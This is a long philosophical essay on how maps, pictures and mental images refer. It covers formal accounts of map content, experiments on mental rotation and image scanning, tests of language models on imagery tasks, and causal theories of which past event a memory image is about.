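A mapmaker can represent the cathedral of Toledo by drawing a cross that looks nothing like it, explaining in a legend what the cross stands for, and putting it at a spot on the sheet that stands for a spot in the city. A portrait can be of Ana in a different way, because she sat for it or because the painter meant it to be of her. On the map, both the marker and its location seem to refer to something. A theory of maps has to explain how they refer and how they combine to represent something accurately or inaccurately.

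People treat maps as something they can accept or reject. King (2024), in *The Contents of Maps*, collects remarks such as "Which do you believe, the map or the GPS?" He takes believing or doubting a map to be an attitude towards its content, so maps must have contents. The remarks don't settle what kind of thing those contents are. Someone who believes a witness believes what the witness told them. Someone who believes a map likewise accepts how it presents an area, whether or not that content has the structure of a sentence. The two formal accounts that later writers discuss most both give map content the structure of a sentence.

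### Two formal accounts

In *Parts and Places* (1999), Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi treat a map as a sheet of coloured regions. A region works like a name and stands for a part of the world, while a colour works like a predicate and stands for a property, such as being under water. Colouring a region is then like completing a predicate with a name.

Their smallest unit that can be true or false is the "atomic map stage", or layer, which consists of all the areas of one colour anywhere on the map. On a world map, the blue of every ocean belongs to a single layer. The layer for a colour F is true if and only if

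(a) the places under F all have the property that F stands for, and

(b) the other places on the map all lack it.

The whole map is true if and only if every layer is true, just as a sentence built with "and" is true if and only if both its halves are.

Casati and Varzi also restrict which places the regions can stand for. If f(p) is the place that region p stands for, then

p is part of q ⇔ f(p) is part of f(q)

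p touches q ⇔ f(p) touches f(q)

The region for France lies inside the region for Europe and touches the region for Italy. The rules for placing these regions cover only containment and contact, so a mirror image of the map would satisfy them equally well. Camp thinks it would be easy to add direction and distance to them.

Ian Pratt's account, from 1993, starts with word-like symbols, such as an envelope for a post office. A marker on the map has two aspects, the symbol X and its position (x, y), and Pratt interprets them separately. A function I assigns something in the world to the symbol, and a function μ assigns a place to the position:

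⟨X, (x, y)⟩ is true ⇔ I(X) is at μ(x, y)

The whole map is true only if all its markers are true and it leaves out nothing of a type it marks. If it has a symbol for post offices, it must show every post office in the area.

Suppose a surveyor divides a parish into nine squares, with north at the top, and marks one church and one well.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | church | | |
| **2** | | | well |
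| **3** | | | |

If missing markers mean nothing, the content of this map is two claims, that there is a church in A1 and that there is a well in C2. If a missing marker means that the feature is absent, the map represents whether each of the nine squares has a church and whether it has a well. Its content is then 9 × 2 = 18 claims, of which sixteen are negative. Two of the negative claims are about the marked squares, that A1 has no well and that C2 has no church.

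The two readings differ greatly in how much they rule out. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possibilities for which squares have a church and which have a well. The two positive claims leave 2¹⁶ = 65,536 of these open, while all eighteen claims together leave only one.

Both formal accounts yield eighteen claims, but they account for the negative ones differently. Casati and Varzi include them in the map's two layers, which contain nine claims each. Pratt assigns one claim to each of the two markers and derives the other sixteen from a rule about the whole map.

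The accounts give different results if the surveyor erases both markers. Blumson points out in *Mental Maps* that a blank map has no layers, so on Casati and Varzi's account it is true whatever the parish is like. He finds this intuitive, because a blank map conveys no information. But it means that a map with one church marker represents the other eight squares as having no church, and once that marker is erased, the map no longer represents any square as having no church. If Pratt's rule covers every symbol in the legend, the blank map represents all nine squares as having neither feature. This seems a better reading than Casati and Varzi's if the map is a finished survey, but a worse one if it is an unused sheet.

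### What a missing marker means

The comparison with sentences is also weakest at clause (b). "Toledo has a cathedral" does not imply that Segovia lacks one. But if mapmakers use grey for mountains, readers take a place without grey to have no mountains. Rescorla calls this the Absence Intuition in *Predication and cartographic representation* (2009), and uses it to argue that maps do not feature predication as logicians since Frege have understood it. Predicating a property of one thing does not generally signify that other things lack it, so he concludes that attaching a marker to a location is a different operation from attaching a predicate to a name.

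Casati and Varzi could restore the analogy by dropping clause (b). The grey layer would then be true as long as the grey places were mountainous, whatever the other places were like. Rescorla objects that this gets the truth conditions wrong. If the grey layer has a gap where the mountain range has none, the map seems to be mistaken.

Aguilera, in *Heterogeneous inference with maps*, quotes another of his arguments. If we delete "Jack" from "Jack is hungry", what remains is neither true nor false, but if we delete a marker from a map, what remains can still be true or false. This argument is weaker than it looks, because deleting the church from the surveyor's map leaves the well, and a conjunction that loses one of its sentences can also still be true or false. The argument would need a map with no markers left, and whether a blank map can be false depends on what missing markers mean, which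 is the point in dispute.

Camp objects instead that clause (b) makes the basic unit of truth too large, because a visitor can check the church in A1 without inspecting the other eight squares. Pratt's account avoids this problem, since each marker is true or false on its own. Pratt also treats the rule about omissions as an instance of a general habit of reasoning, in which we assume things are normal unless someone mentions that they aren't.

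Camp thinks the Absence Intuition is strong for published maps meant for general navigation and much weaker for other maps. If someone sketches the way from a hotel to a party and marks a petrol station to help a guest find the crucial turn just after it, nobody concludes that there are no other petrol stations on the route. John Kulvicki mentions official sea charts, which include only buildings that a sailor can see from the water and use.

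Such cases suggest that readers infer absence from what they assume about the mapmaker, and Blumson uses this idea to defend predication. He accepts the version without clause (b) and explains the inferred absence as conversational implicature, which is what a hearer may infer from a remark beyond what it states. If two people are choosing between Spain and Portugal and one says that Portugal is too mountainous, the other can infer that Spain is not. Similarly, a reader can infer that there are no mountains in the gap, because a cooperative mapmaker who knew of any there would have coloured it grey.

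Rescorla anticipated this reply. Suppose somebody cuts out every part of the map that isn't grey. Without clause (b), the cut map and the whole map are true in exactly the same circumstances, so he thinks they should prompt the same inferences. But only the whole map suggests a gap in the range.

Blumson answers that two representations can have the same truth conditions but different implicatures. In the conversation about Spain and Portugal, "Portugal is too mountainous" implies nothing about Australia. Adding "and Australia is Australia" leaves the truth conditions unchanged but brings Australia into the conversation, so a hearer might wonder why the speaker did not call Australia mountainous too. Similarly, the whole map brings in the places in the gap, while the cut map leaves them out.

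This seems to meet the objection, and it gives blank parts of the sheet a role. On Blumson's view, the seven empty squares of the parish map refer to the land without ascribing anything to it.

The sixteen denials behave like implicatures in one respect. A speaker can withdraw an implicature without self-contradiction, and a surveyor can print "not all wells shown" under the map without contradicting its claim that there is a well in C2. Someone who thinks the denials are part of the map's content would have to reply that the note changes the rules for reading the symbols.

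Kulvicki offers a way to count the denials as content while keeping predication. He suggests that map symbols come in families whose members exclude one another. If blue stands for water, green for land and beige for beach, no point can be two of these colours, just as no place can be both sea and dry land. Having no marker from a family is also a predicate, the family's zero value. Each empty square on the parish map would then carry two predicates, "no church" and "no well". Camp finds the idea attractive and thinks it describes something deep about maps, but objects that it doesn't explain why maps should work this way if they combine their parts as sentences do.

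### Maps of no particular place

Camp describes two maps that seem complete even though nobody has settled which places their locations stand for. If locations on a map were names, both maps should be incomplete. One is a plan of the estate she would build if she won the lottery, with a pond, gardens, a circular driveway and a grand house. She hasn't chosen a site or a scale, but the plan still fits some ways the world could be and not others, and if she won she could give it to an architect as an instruction. The other is a single layout that the head of a drugstore chain draws for all its branches, showing where to put the toothbrushes, cosmetics and soda. Once the staff have followed it, customers can use copies to find their way around any branch.

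The places on the estate plan don't have unspoken names. When a person exclaims "Gone!", the hearer can supply the missing subject, but nobody can supply names for these places, because the owner hasn't picked any names. The drugstore layout differs from names in another way. The same location on it stands for one shelf for a customer in the Boston branch and another shelf for a customer in Chicago, whereas "Toledo" still names the same city when the speaker moves to another town.

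Camp suggests that locations on such maps are closer to quantifiers, the expressions "some" and "every". The plan of the estate can be put roughly as

there are places p, q and r, arranged like this, with a pond at p, a garden at q and a house at r.

The drugstore layout is true of a branch if the branch's goods are arranged as the layout shows. When used as the chain's master plan, the layout is true only if every branch follows that arrangement.

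Aguilera denies that maps can express quantification. Venn diagrams can, because their regions stand for sets and a point stands for membership of a set, while a region on a map stands for physical space. Camp agrees that maps can express very little of this kind. A map can't show that somebody in a red shirt is carrying a gun without putting that person somewhere, and it can't show that everybody in a red shirt is carrying one. However, the plan of the estate leaves open which places it concerns, and Aguilera's comparison with Venn diagrams doesn't explain how it can do that.

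Modelling her account of maps on the estate, Camp proposes that a map is true if and only if there is a region of the world where the things its markers stand for have the same spatial arrangement as the markers. She leaves the details for later work, but one of them matters for reference. Suppose the surveyor puts the well in the wrong square, and a parish in another country happens to have a church and a well in exactly the squares shown. The map then meets Camp's condition because the other parish fits it, even though it is an inaccurate map of the surveyor's parish. To avoid this result, the condition needs either markers that stand for particular things, such as St Mary's church, or a target, which here is the surveyor's parish.

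Locations on a map act like "some place such that" when a plan is for no place in particular, and more like names once something ties the plan to a definite piece of land. Even then, they differ from the names in a language, because nobody learns them one at a time. *Maps and Meaning*, an earlier paper by Blumson, raises this as an objection to Casati and Varzi. Any change in the shape of a coloured area produces a different region, so there are infinitely many regions to understand. Someone who understood only the blue and green layers of the world map could understand just four maps: one with both colours, one with only blue, one with only green, and an empty one. With n layers the number is 2ⁿ, which is still finite. The rules about containment and contact don't help enough, because we can use them to work out what one region stands for only if we already know what others stand for.

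A coordinate system would solve the problem. Suppose one corner of a 1:50,000 map, with north at the top, stands for a known crossroads. Then a point 4 cm to the right of the corner and 6 cm above it stands for the place 2 km east and 3 km north of the crossroads. A reader who knows the rule can work out what any other point stands for. *Maps and Meaning* argues that such a rule would replace Casati and Varzi's account instead of completing it, since the rule would give the content of whole maps directly. The rule leaves Pratt's account intact, because μ can be a rule of this kind.

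Many maps, including sketches on napkins and printed tourist maps, have no coordinates. Camp observes that readers rely on landmarks to work out what the rest of the map represents. If the map is flat and to scale, they need four numbers to match it to the ground: a scale, an angle of rotation, and a shift in each of two directions. Identifying two landmarks is just enough, because each landmark's position on the ground supplies two numbers. If a church and a bridge are 4 cm apart on the napkin and 400 m apart in the town, 1 cm stands for 100 m, and the direction from the church to the bridge shows how to turn the napkin. Every other point on the napkin then stands for a definite place.

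If only two landmarks anchor a map, they can never be in the wrong position relative to each other, because the reader uses them to decide how to lay the map down. Swapping the cross and the square on the sketch map of Toledo was a mistake only because north was at the top. Without that convention, a reader would turn the paper round and have a correct map with south at the top. Adding a north arrow, a printed scale or a third landmark makes it possible to place the landmarks incorrectly.

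Landmarks also differ in how firmly they tie a map to a particular place. Camp says that London Bridge could move to Alaska and still be London Bridge, but perhaps nothing in another place could be the Grand Canyon. If so, a marker for the canyon would tie its location on the map to one part of the world because it stands for the canyon, even if the map had no coordinates.

### Whether markers are predicates

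The estate and drugstore examples count against treating locations as names, but markers might still be predicates of whatever places satisfy the plan. Camp argues against this too. Speakers of a language can combine almost any predicate with almost any subject, because predication only applies the property to the thing. A marker on a map can stand for almost anything, and can even be a word, but a mapmaker can use it only to show that something is at a location. Camp compares maps to family trees, in which two lines meeting at a point always mean common ancestry. It is simpler to say that ancestry is built into the tree's way of combining names than to call the tree a set of sentences whose author happens to care only about ancestors. In her view, space is built into maps in the same way.

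Camp also looks for anything on a map that works like word order. "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" contain the same words, but one can be true while the other is false. On a map, putting a gun marker and a red-shirt marker in the same place gives the same result in either order. Some maps do include information about their other information. A disease map might use hue for the most common disease in a district, saturation for how common it is, and texture for how reliable the figures are. The texture qualifies the hue and saturation, but Camp attributes this to what the texture stands for, not to how the mapmaker has combined it with the colours.

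Finally, Camp denies that a map combines its parts as "and" combines sentences. If it did, it would make no difference whether a printer put the layers on one sheet or side by side on several. But with several sheets, the printer could correct the coastline on the blue sheet and forget the green one. Such a partial correction is impossible to draw on a single sheet, because moving one marker shifts it relative to all the others. This argument works well against separate sheets, but it is less clear that it works against Pratt's pairs of symbols and positions, as Camp thinks it does. Changing the church's coordinates in a list also changes what follows from them about its distance from the well, so nothing is left to correct unless the old distances were written down separately.

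Blumson agrees that maps resemble what they represent, but denies that this gives them a different kind of structure from language. He separates the rules of a system from people's reasons for using it. Quotation marks, for example, let us use a word to stand for that same word. People could have adopted this system because the resemblance is obvious, or by convention, and its rules would be the same either way. Likewise, the resemblance between a map and the land explains why a map is handier than a list of coordinates, but the rules that give the map its content could be those of names and predicates. This answers arguments from resemblance alone, but does little to answer Camp's point that markers can only mean "here", since Blumson accepts that maps can represent only what they can resemble in the relevant respects. He thinks this limit doesn't affect his own question of whether the structure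 of thought is like that of a language.

Aguilera gives up the logicians' notion of a predicate and defends a more basic one, which she takes from Wilfrid Sellars. On this notion, predication occurs wherever one thing picks something out and another characterises it. The characterising does not require a separate symbol. If we write the letter A above the letter B to show that one thing is above another, the arrangement of the letters expresses what the words "is above" would express in a sentence.

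Aguilera's main example is the map of the London Underground. The label "Victoria" picks out a station, the light blue picks out a line, and a ring characterises a station as an interchange. A line running between two stations shows that they are connected, but no symbol stands for connection itself. Aguilera sorts the symbols by whether repeated uses of a symbol stand for one thing or several. The light blue stands for the same line everywhere, so it refers, while each ring characterises a different station. Camp notices the same contrast but treats it only as a rule about whether a marker may appear more than once on a map.

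Aguilera posits predication in maps to explain how people reason from maps and sentences together. Sally has heard that a single cash fare between zones 1 and 2 is £5.90. She sees on the map that Victoria is in zone 1 and Brixton in zone 2, and concludes that her journey will cost £5.90, without first having to put what the map shows into words. Aguilera explains the inference by saying that the sentence's predicates partly overlap with the map's predicative structure. She takes the idea of such mixed inferences from Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy, but they explained them by the information that the two premises carry, however each is structured. Sally's reasoning is compatible with their explanation, so it doesn't show that the map contains predicates.

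Aguilera and Rescorla disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rescorla says maps lack the logicians' kind of predicate, which can combine with "some" and "every" and occur apart from any particular thing. Aguilera accepts that only language has predicates of this kind. Her weaker notion of a predicate is still useful for understanding reference, because it distinguishes the parts of a map that pick something out from the parts that characterise it, even when both are patches of colour.

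### How a label attaches to a thing

It takes some work to say what a printed place name contributes to a map, even though place names seem to be the plainest case of reference. In *Tagging*, Greenberg (2019) gives an account of picture labels that he means to extend to maps, which he treats as a kind of picture. His example is a drawing of a cube, a sphere and a tetrahedron, each labeled with its name. If the artist swaps the words "cube" and "sphere", the drawing becomes inaccurate, even though it contains the same shapes and words.

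One obstacle is that artists attach labels in several ways. They may put a word inside the shape, close beside it, or along its edge, as with the names of rivers, or they may join the two with a line. These conventions conflict, since a word beside one shape is usually inside something else, such as the background. A connecting line always wins. Otherwise readers use common sense, including the fact that "sphere" probably belongs with the round thing. Greenberg treats all this as a matter of finding out which link the artist intended. The links themselves are abstract:

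T = ⟨P, tag⟩

Here P is the picture without its labels, and "tag" is a function that takes a region of P and gives a pair ⟨s, r⟩, where s is the label and r is a relation.

The relation r is necessary because labels apply to things in different ways. On a picture of a woman, "Professor" ascribes a property to her, while "Kiara" identifies her. On a map of New Jersey, "08816" is the postal code of an area, not its name or a description of it. The relation r turns each label into a property: being a professor, being identical with Kiara, or having the postal code 08816.

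It would be natural to add this property to the content of the picture, but a set of scenes, which is how many theorists model that content, gives it nothing to attach to. The set has no record of which patch of the drawing goes with which object. Greenberg therefore uses a structured content, in which each region of the picture comes with a list

⟨o, G₁, …, Gₙ⟩

where o is the object that the region depicts and the Gs are the properties that the picture ascribes to it. A region also has a direction from the viewpoint. The picture is accurate if and only if each object lies in the direction of its region and has all the properties on its list. A label simply adds one more property, and so "cube" ends up ascribed to the object in a particular direction.

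In this account, the artist's intentions and the picture's causal history determine which object the region depicts, as in the case of Cubey, and the label does not. If Ana sits for a portrait and somebody writes the name of her twin, "Inés", across it, the portrait still depicts Ana but wrongly identifies her as Inés. In Aguilera's account of the Underground map, by contrast, the label picks out the station and the rest of the map characterises it.

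When a marker's label and location don't match on an ordinary map, it seems that either could be the error. Suppose a map of Toledo has a cross labelled "Cathedral" where the Alcázar stands. Two surveyors could produce this same map through different mistakes. One might have measured the Alcázar's position correctly but mistaken the building for the cathedral. The other might have known which building was the cathedral but measured its position badly. In Greenberg's terms, the first surveyor's cross depicts the Alcázar in the right place, but the label ascribes a false identity to it. The second surveyor's cross depicts the cathedral in the wrong place, and its label is correct.

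## Whether mental images carry content of their own

A map usually has labels or a legend, so a reader can look up what a cross stands for. A person picturing Toledo has only the image and any thoughts that accompany it. Some philosophers have concluded that the accompanying thoughts, not the image, determine what the person is thinking.

### The man on the slope

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A picture of an old man walking up a steep path with a stick would look the same if he were sliding downhill in that position. So something other than the image seems to determine whether a person who has it in mind is thinking of a climb or a slide. *Images and thinking*, a critique of such arguments, sums up the lesson many philosophers drew: "Images cannot fix the content of thought".

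Fodor, who revived the idea of a mental language, argued along similar lines. Burnston (2020), in *Fodor on imagistic mental representations*, reconstructs the argument using the thought that John is tall. An image of John may show a tall man, but it also shows whether he is heavy and whether he is standing up. No part of the image singles out his height as a predicate would. Images also cannot express "not" or "every". Fodor accepted that people have images and that images help with some tasks, but he held that an image contributes to thought only when the thinker uses it "under a description", that is, together with a mental sentence that specifies how to interpret it.

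The images in these examples leave some things open, but they can still have content. The image of the man fits a climb and a slide, but not a swimmer or an empty path. The sentence "There is a man on the path" also fits both a climb and a slide, and nobody infers that it is meaningless. Part of the ambiguity comes from using a still image, since a moving one would show whether the man was going up or down. The image of John has a different problem, which is that it has more content than the thought that he is tall, because it presents his height, build and posture all at once.

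The description must get its meaning from something too. Fodor answers that mental words get their meaning from their links with the world, without anyone interpreting them. But then an image could get some of its content the same way, for instance because it came from seeing a man climb. Wittgenstein raised much the same doubt about words and rules as he did about pictures, so his example doesn't favour mental sentences over images.

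Burnston also objects that Fodor's position makes mental images redundant. On Fodor's view, the process that draws a mental image works from sentences, and so does the process that reads it. The first process must already have everything useful in the image in the form of sentences, so it could pass them straight to the second. Yet diagrams can make problems easier to solve. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon found that a program needed 138 search steps to solve a pulley problem when the facts were in a list of sentences, but only seven when the same facts were arranged by location, as in a diagram. This seems to give a mind a good reason to use images. Burnston concludes that if images contribute anything to thinking, some mental processes must operate on them directly.

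### Turning objects and crossing an island

In the 1970s, psychologists began to look for such processes by measuring how long people take to do tasks that seem to need imagery. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Each person saw 1,600 pairs. In half, both drawings showed the same object, often at different angles. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. The participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as quickly as they could without making mistakes.

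People took about 1 second to recognize that two objects matched when both were at the same angle. The time increased linearly with the angle between the objects, reaching 4 to 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person. Shepard and Metzler estimated the average speed of rotation at roughly 60° per second. All eight participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

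Half of the matching pairs differed by a turn of the drawing on the page, and the other half by a turn of the object in depth. A turn in depth changes the lengths and angles of the lines on the page, but people judged these pairs just as fast. So whatever they turned in their minds represented a solid object and wasn't simply a copy of the flat drawing.

Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, tested whether images also preserve distances. Eleven students memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven places on it, including a hut, a well and a lake. They practised until they could draw every place within 0.64 cm of its true position. Then, without the map, they pictured the island, focused on one place and heard the name of another. If the second place was on the map, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button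 when it arrived. The seven places formed 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. Average response time rose almost linearly with distance, with a correlation of 0.97.

Kosslyn and colleagues tested whether the students had stored the island as a list and needed longer to reach entries further down. They taught the map to eleven other students, who also pictured it and focused on the first place, but only had to decide as fast as possible whether the second place was on the map. These students answered more quickly, and the correlation between response time and distance fell to 0.09. In another experiment, people took longer to scan greater distances along an imagined row of letters even when the number of letters in between was the same, which a simple list would not explain.

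### Acting out what one knows

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, thought that such results might reveal only what people know about the world. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, he asks readers to imagine dropping a ball from ten feet and then from five. The first fall takes longer in the imagination, presumably because people know that a longer fall takes more time and imagine it accordingly, not because gravity acts on mental images.

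People may even imagine a falling object wrongly. In unpublished experiments, Ian Howard dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through a hole. The timing of their attempts showed that they expected the rings to fall at a constant speed, and heavier rings to fall faster. Real rings accelerate as they fall, at a rate that doesn't depend on their weight. Pylyshyn expects imagined falls to follow the same mistaken beliefs.

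The island experiment is open to the same explanation. The students knew that a speck takes longer to fly further, so when the experimenters asked them to imagine a flight, they may have made the longer flights last longer. This would also explain the second group's results, because nobody asked those students to imagine a flight. Kosslyn and colleagues considered 21 distances too many to fake, and no student guessed what the experiment was for. But on Pylyshyn's account, the students only needed to know how far apart the places were, and they had just learned to draw them accurately. His account leaves open how they stored those distances.

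This explanation works less well for the rotation experiment. Shepard and Metzler asked people for a quick judgement and did not ask them to imagine a rotation. If people could have reached the answer without going through the angles in between, they had no reason to spend several seconds acting out the turn. Something about how they represented the objects seems to have ruled out a shortcut. Pylyshyn allows for limits of this kind. He thinks that what happens in an image depends on what the person intends and knows and on how the mind is built, and that the main problem in studying imagery is to separate these influences.

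### A different process for every format

John Anderson thought that behaviour could never show whether images are like pictures or like sentences. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, points out that a format predicts nothing until we add the processes that use it. Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had argued that gradual rotation makes sense for an image but not for a description, because a description could turn an object through 180° in one step by swapping "left" with "right". Anderson replied that an image could do this too. A program that stores an image as points turns each point (x, y) through an angle θ by computing

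(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

Computing an image's new orientation takes the same amount of work for a 180° turn as for a 1° turn. To explain why Shepard and Metzler's response times rose in a straight line with the angle, a theorist has to assume that the image turns in small steps. A theorist who explains the task with descriptions instead of images can assume that the recorded orientation changes in small steps, and will predict the same line.

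Anderson then made the point general. Suppose that a theory of pictures has an encoding process E₁, which turns a stimulus S into an internal picture, a process T₁, which transforms the picture, and a decoding process D₁, which turns the result into a response. Suppose also that a function f translates each picture into a description, that no two pictures get the same description, and that another computable function, f⁻¹, translates back. The processes of a rival theory can then be

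E₂(S) = f(E₁(S))

T₂(d) = f(T₁(f⁻¹(d)))

D₂(d) = D₁(f⁻¹(d))

where d is any description. The translations cancel out, so

D₂(T₂(E₂(S))) = D₁(T₁(E₁(S)))

and both theories predict the same response to every stimulus. A theorist can also match response times by choosing how long each step takes.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. Among other things, he disputed the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. Another weakness is that the rival theory still relies on pictures. Under the formula for T₂, it turns an object by translating the description into a picture, turning the picture, and translating the result back into a description. A more direct process may exist, as it does for rotation, but the proof doesn't guarantee one that a brain could plausibly carry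 out.

Anderson's argument still undermines many inferences from behaviour to format. For instance, Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that the rates at which people scanned images were highly correlated with their rates for scanning things they could see. They concluded that the mind represents images and perceived things in similar ways. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that images are like pictures unless perception uses picture-like vehicles, and Anderson had noted that his opponents disagreed about that too.

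Both sides of the dispute about format also assume that images have content. In both theories of rotation, the participant represents a certain shape at a certain angle and can be wrong about it.

### Visual cortex and people without imagery

Anderson made an exception for evidence from physiology, which might show what the vehicles are. In the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. In 1995, a team led by Kosslyn scanned people as they imagined objects at different sizes with their eyes closed. Larger images activated parts of this area that normally respond to things further from the centre of view. In 1999, Kosslyn's team reported that magnetic stimulation of the area slowed people's judgements about both imagined stripes and stripes they could see.

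The second result matters because activity in the visual cortex might otherwise be only a by-product of imagining. Pylyshyn still denies that images are two-dimensional displays in the brain, and he argues that the capacity for imagery is independent of the capacity for vision. The rotation experiment gives him some support. People can mentally rotate a solid object in depth as easily as in the plane of the page, and a flat layout of the visual field is not enough to represent such an object.

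Between 1 and 4 per cent of people report having no conscious visual imagery, a condition called aphantasia. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) says that people with aphantasia do almost as well as everyone else on imagery tasks, which they should fail if the tasks required images. In the paper's own experiment, one of the 100 participants had the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of imagery and the fifth-highest score on the imagery task.

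People with aphantasia often say that they solve such tasks in words. They may instead have images of which they are unaware, or they may represent where things are without representing how they look. It is hard to decide between these explanations from reports of experience. Anderson remarked that a programmer could make a computer report picture-like images from a database of propositions, so its reports would reveal little about how it represented the information. Likewise, a person's report of having no images reveals little about how that person represents the information.

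### Formats as permitted operations

If a format has testable consequences only together with a process, it may help to include the process in the definition of a format. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo define a format by the transformations that a system's vehicles can undergo. They compare vehicles to the moving parts of an action figure. "Inner constraints" limit the values a vehicle can take, just as an arm may click between three positions instead of swinging freely. "Outer constraints" limit how the value of one vehicle can vary with the values of others, just as moving one leg may force the other to move.

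Suppose one system stores a separate position for each of the ten cubes in a Shepard and Metzler object, while another stores the object's shape once, plus a single number for its orientation. The first system can distort the object by moving one cube without the others, whereas the second can only turn the object as a whole. If the second system's orientation number can change only in small steps, it will take longer to turn the object through larger angles. The two systems have different formats, which helps explain what each can do, even though neither contains anything that looks like a picture or reads like a sentence.

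In *Frames of Discovery and the Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani argue that pictures and sentences are poor models for formats in the mind, partly because no reader interprets a brain state. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, they illustrate the limits of such comparisons with the place cells of the hippocampus, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular spot. The cells resemble a map in that activity in one tends to produce activity in cells for nearby spots, though these cells need not be close together in the brain. The same system also seems to help with tasks that involve no physical space, so its format does not determine what it represents.

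On this definition, Anderson's theorist can no longer keep the format of a theory fixed while freely changing its processes. Several sets of constraints may still fit the same response times, and choosing between them requires evidence about the vehicles themselves. Given the definition, that evidence should show which states can change independently and in what steps. We would not need to decide whether those states should be called pictures.

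### Language models on imagery tasks

Language models provide a new kind of test, because an experimenter can give them an imagery task entirely in words. McCarty and Morales adapted a task that Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published in 1989. In one item, people imagine a capital D, turn it 90° to the left and attach a J to the bottom. Most see at once that the result looks like an umbrella. McCarty and Morales used 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones, which could not have been in the models' training data. Judges rated how well each answer described a drawing of the result, on a scale from 1 to 5.

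The human participants averaged 2.85, GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65. Another OpenAI model, o3, averaged 3.13, which was not significantly higher than the human average under the paper's strict threshold for multiple comparisons. When o3 also generated a picture at each step, its average fell to 2.77.

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for how the models solve these items. The models may reason only with something like sentences, they may reason that way but draw on what they learned from images in training, or they may form something like internal pictures. If either of the first two is right, a system can solve the items without picture-like vehicles, so a person's success on them is not enough to show that the person used any. But it would not follow that people solve the items the same way, since different processes can produce the same answers. The comparison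 is also uneven, because people had to imagine the shapes without drawing, while the models could write out long chains of reasoning. GPT-5's average dropped to 2.04 when it was limited to minimal reasoning.

A prompt without pictures doesn't rule out the influence of vision either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text. They subtracted a model's average vector for images from its average vector for text and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction v. They then removed that direction from the model's activations h while it worked on problems in words:

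h → h − (h·v)v

Removing the direction from Chameleon-7B lowered its accuracy at following written directions by 27.6 percentage points and raised its accuracy on true-or-false logic by 5.6. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, lowered its accuracy at following written directions by only 2 points. The method also impaired performance on written versions of mental rotation and paper folding. Training on images had evidently changed how the models handled spatial problems in words, although Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the models' internal format resembles an image.

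A model can succeed on the letter items without having a general ability to rotate things. On a 90° rotation task in *Spatial-IQ* (2026), eight models scored between 3.5 and 40.1 per cent, while people scored 46.4 per cent. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that most of the models it tested could read rotated text but almost never predicted how a string would look after a 180° turn, even when given the string as plain text.

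Giving models pictures has helped less than one might expect. Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, gave a model a tool that could draw and rotate solid objects, but its accuracy never exceeded 62.5 per cent. They attribute this to the model's weakness at extracting depth and motion from images. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), GPT-5's score on one test rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text version of the information already in the image. The model could use the text better than the image. Anderson's argument would lead us to expect this, because a picture is useful only to a system with processes that can use it.

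These tests all measure how good the answers are, whereas Shepard and Metzler inferred rotation from how long the answers took. *MentisOculi* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, comes closer to their method. People spent more time on harder puzzles, but Gemini 3 did not write more tokens for them. However, token counts measure only written reasoning, and a model could go through intermediate orientations within its layers without writing more. Researchers would have to examine its activations to find out whether it does.

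## What makes a memory image about one past event

A memory image seems to be of a particular occasion, but it can be hard to say which one. Suppose Clara has dinner with her friend Pablo at the same restaurant every month. In March, Pablo told her he was getting married. In May, a waiter dropped a tray of glasses. Clara now pictures Pablo telling her his news while a waiter drops a tray behind him. The image could be of the March dinner with one mistake, of the May dinner with a different mistake, of both dinners, or of neither.

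A memory image can fit two events equally well, so fit alone doesn't determine which one it is about. Suppose the image presents ten features. Eight of them, such as the table and the lamps, belong to all twelve of the year's dinners. The March and May dinners each have one of the other two, the news and the tray, so they match nine features each, and the other ten dinners match eight.

Theories of memory also have to deal with dreams and with images that match a past event only by coincidence. Suppose Clara dreams of a dinner at the restaurant and pictures it the next morning. The dinner never took place, yet she can apparently remember it rightly or wrongly. Or suppose her brother invents a story about her setting fire to a tablecloth there when she was five, and after hearing it several times she can picture the flames. She did in fact set fire to a tablecloth there at that age, but her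 brother never knew about it and the experience left no trace in her memory.

### Following the trace back

The best-known answer comes from C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher's 1966 article *Remembering*. On their causal theory, a person remembers a past event only if

1. the person now represents the event with reasonable accuracy,
2. the person experienced it, and
3. that experience produced a lasting state in the person, which now helps to produce the representation.

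The lasting state is called a memory trace, or engram. It distinguishes remembering from relearning. If Clara had completely forgotten the March dinner and then read about it in her old diary, she could represent it accurately, but the diary would connect her image to the dinner, rather than a trace the dinner left in her.

Openshaw and Michaelian, in *Reference in remembering* (2024), observe that the trace also seems to determine which event a memory is of. The memory is of the event the person was experiencing when the trace formed, much as a name, on the causal account, refers to the thing its chain of use began with. If only the March dinner left the trace behind Clara's image, the image is of that dinner and the tray is a mistake.

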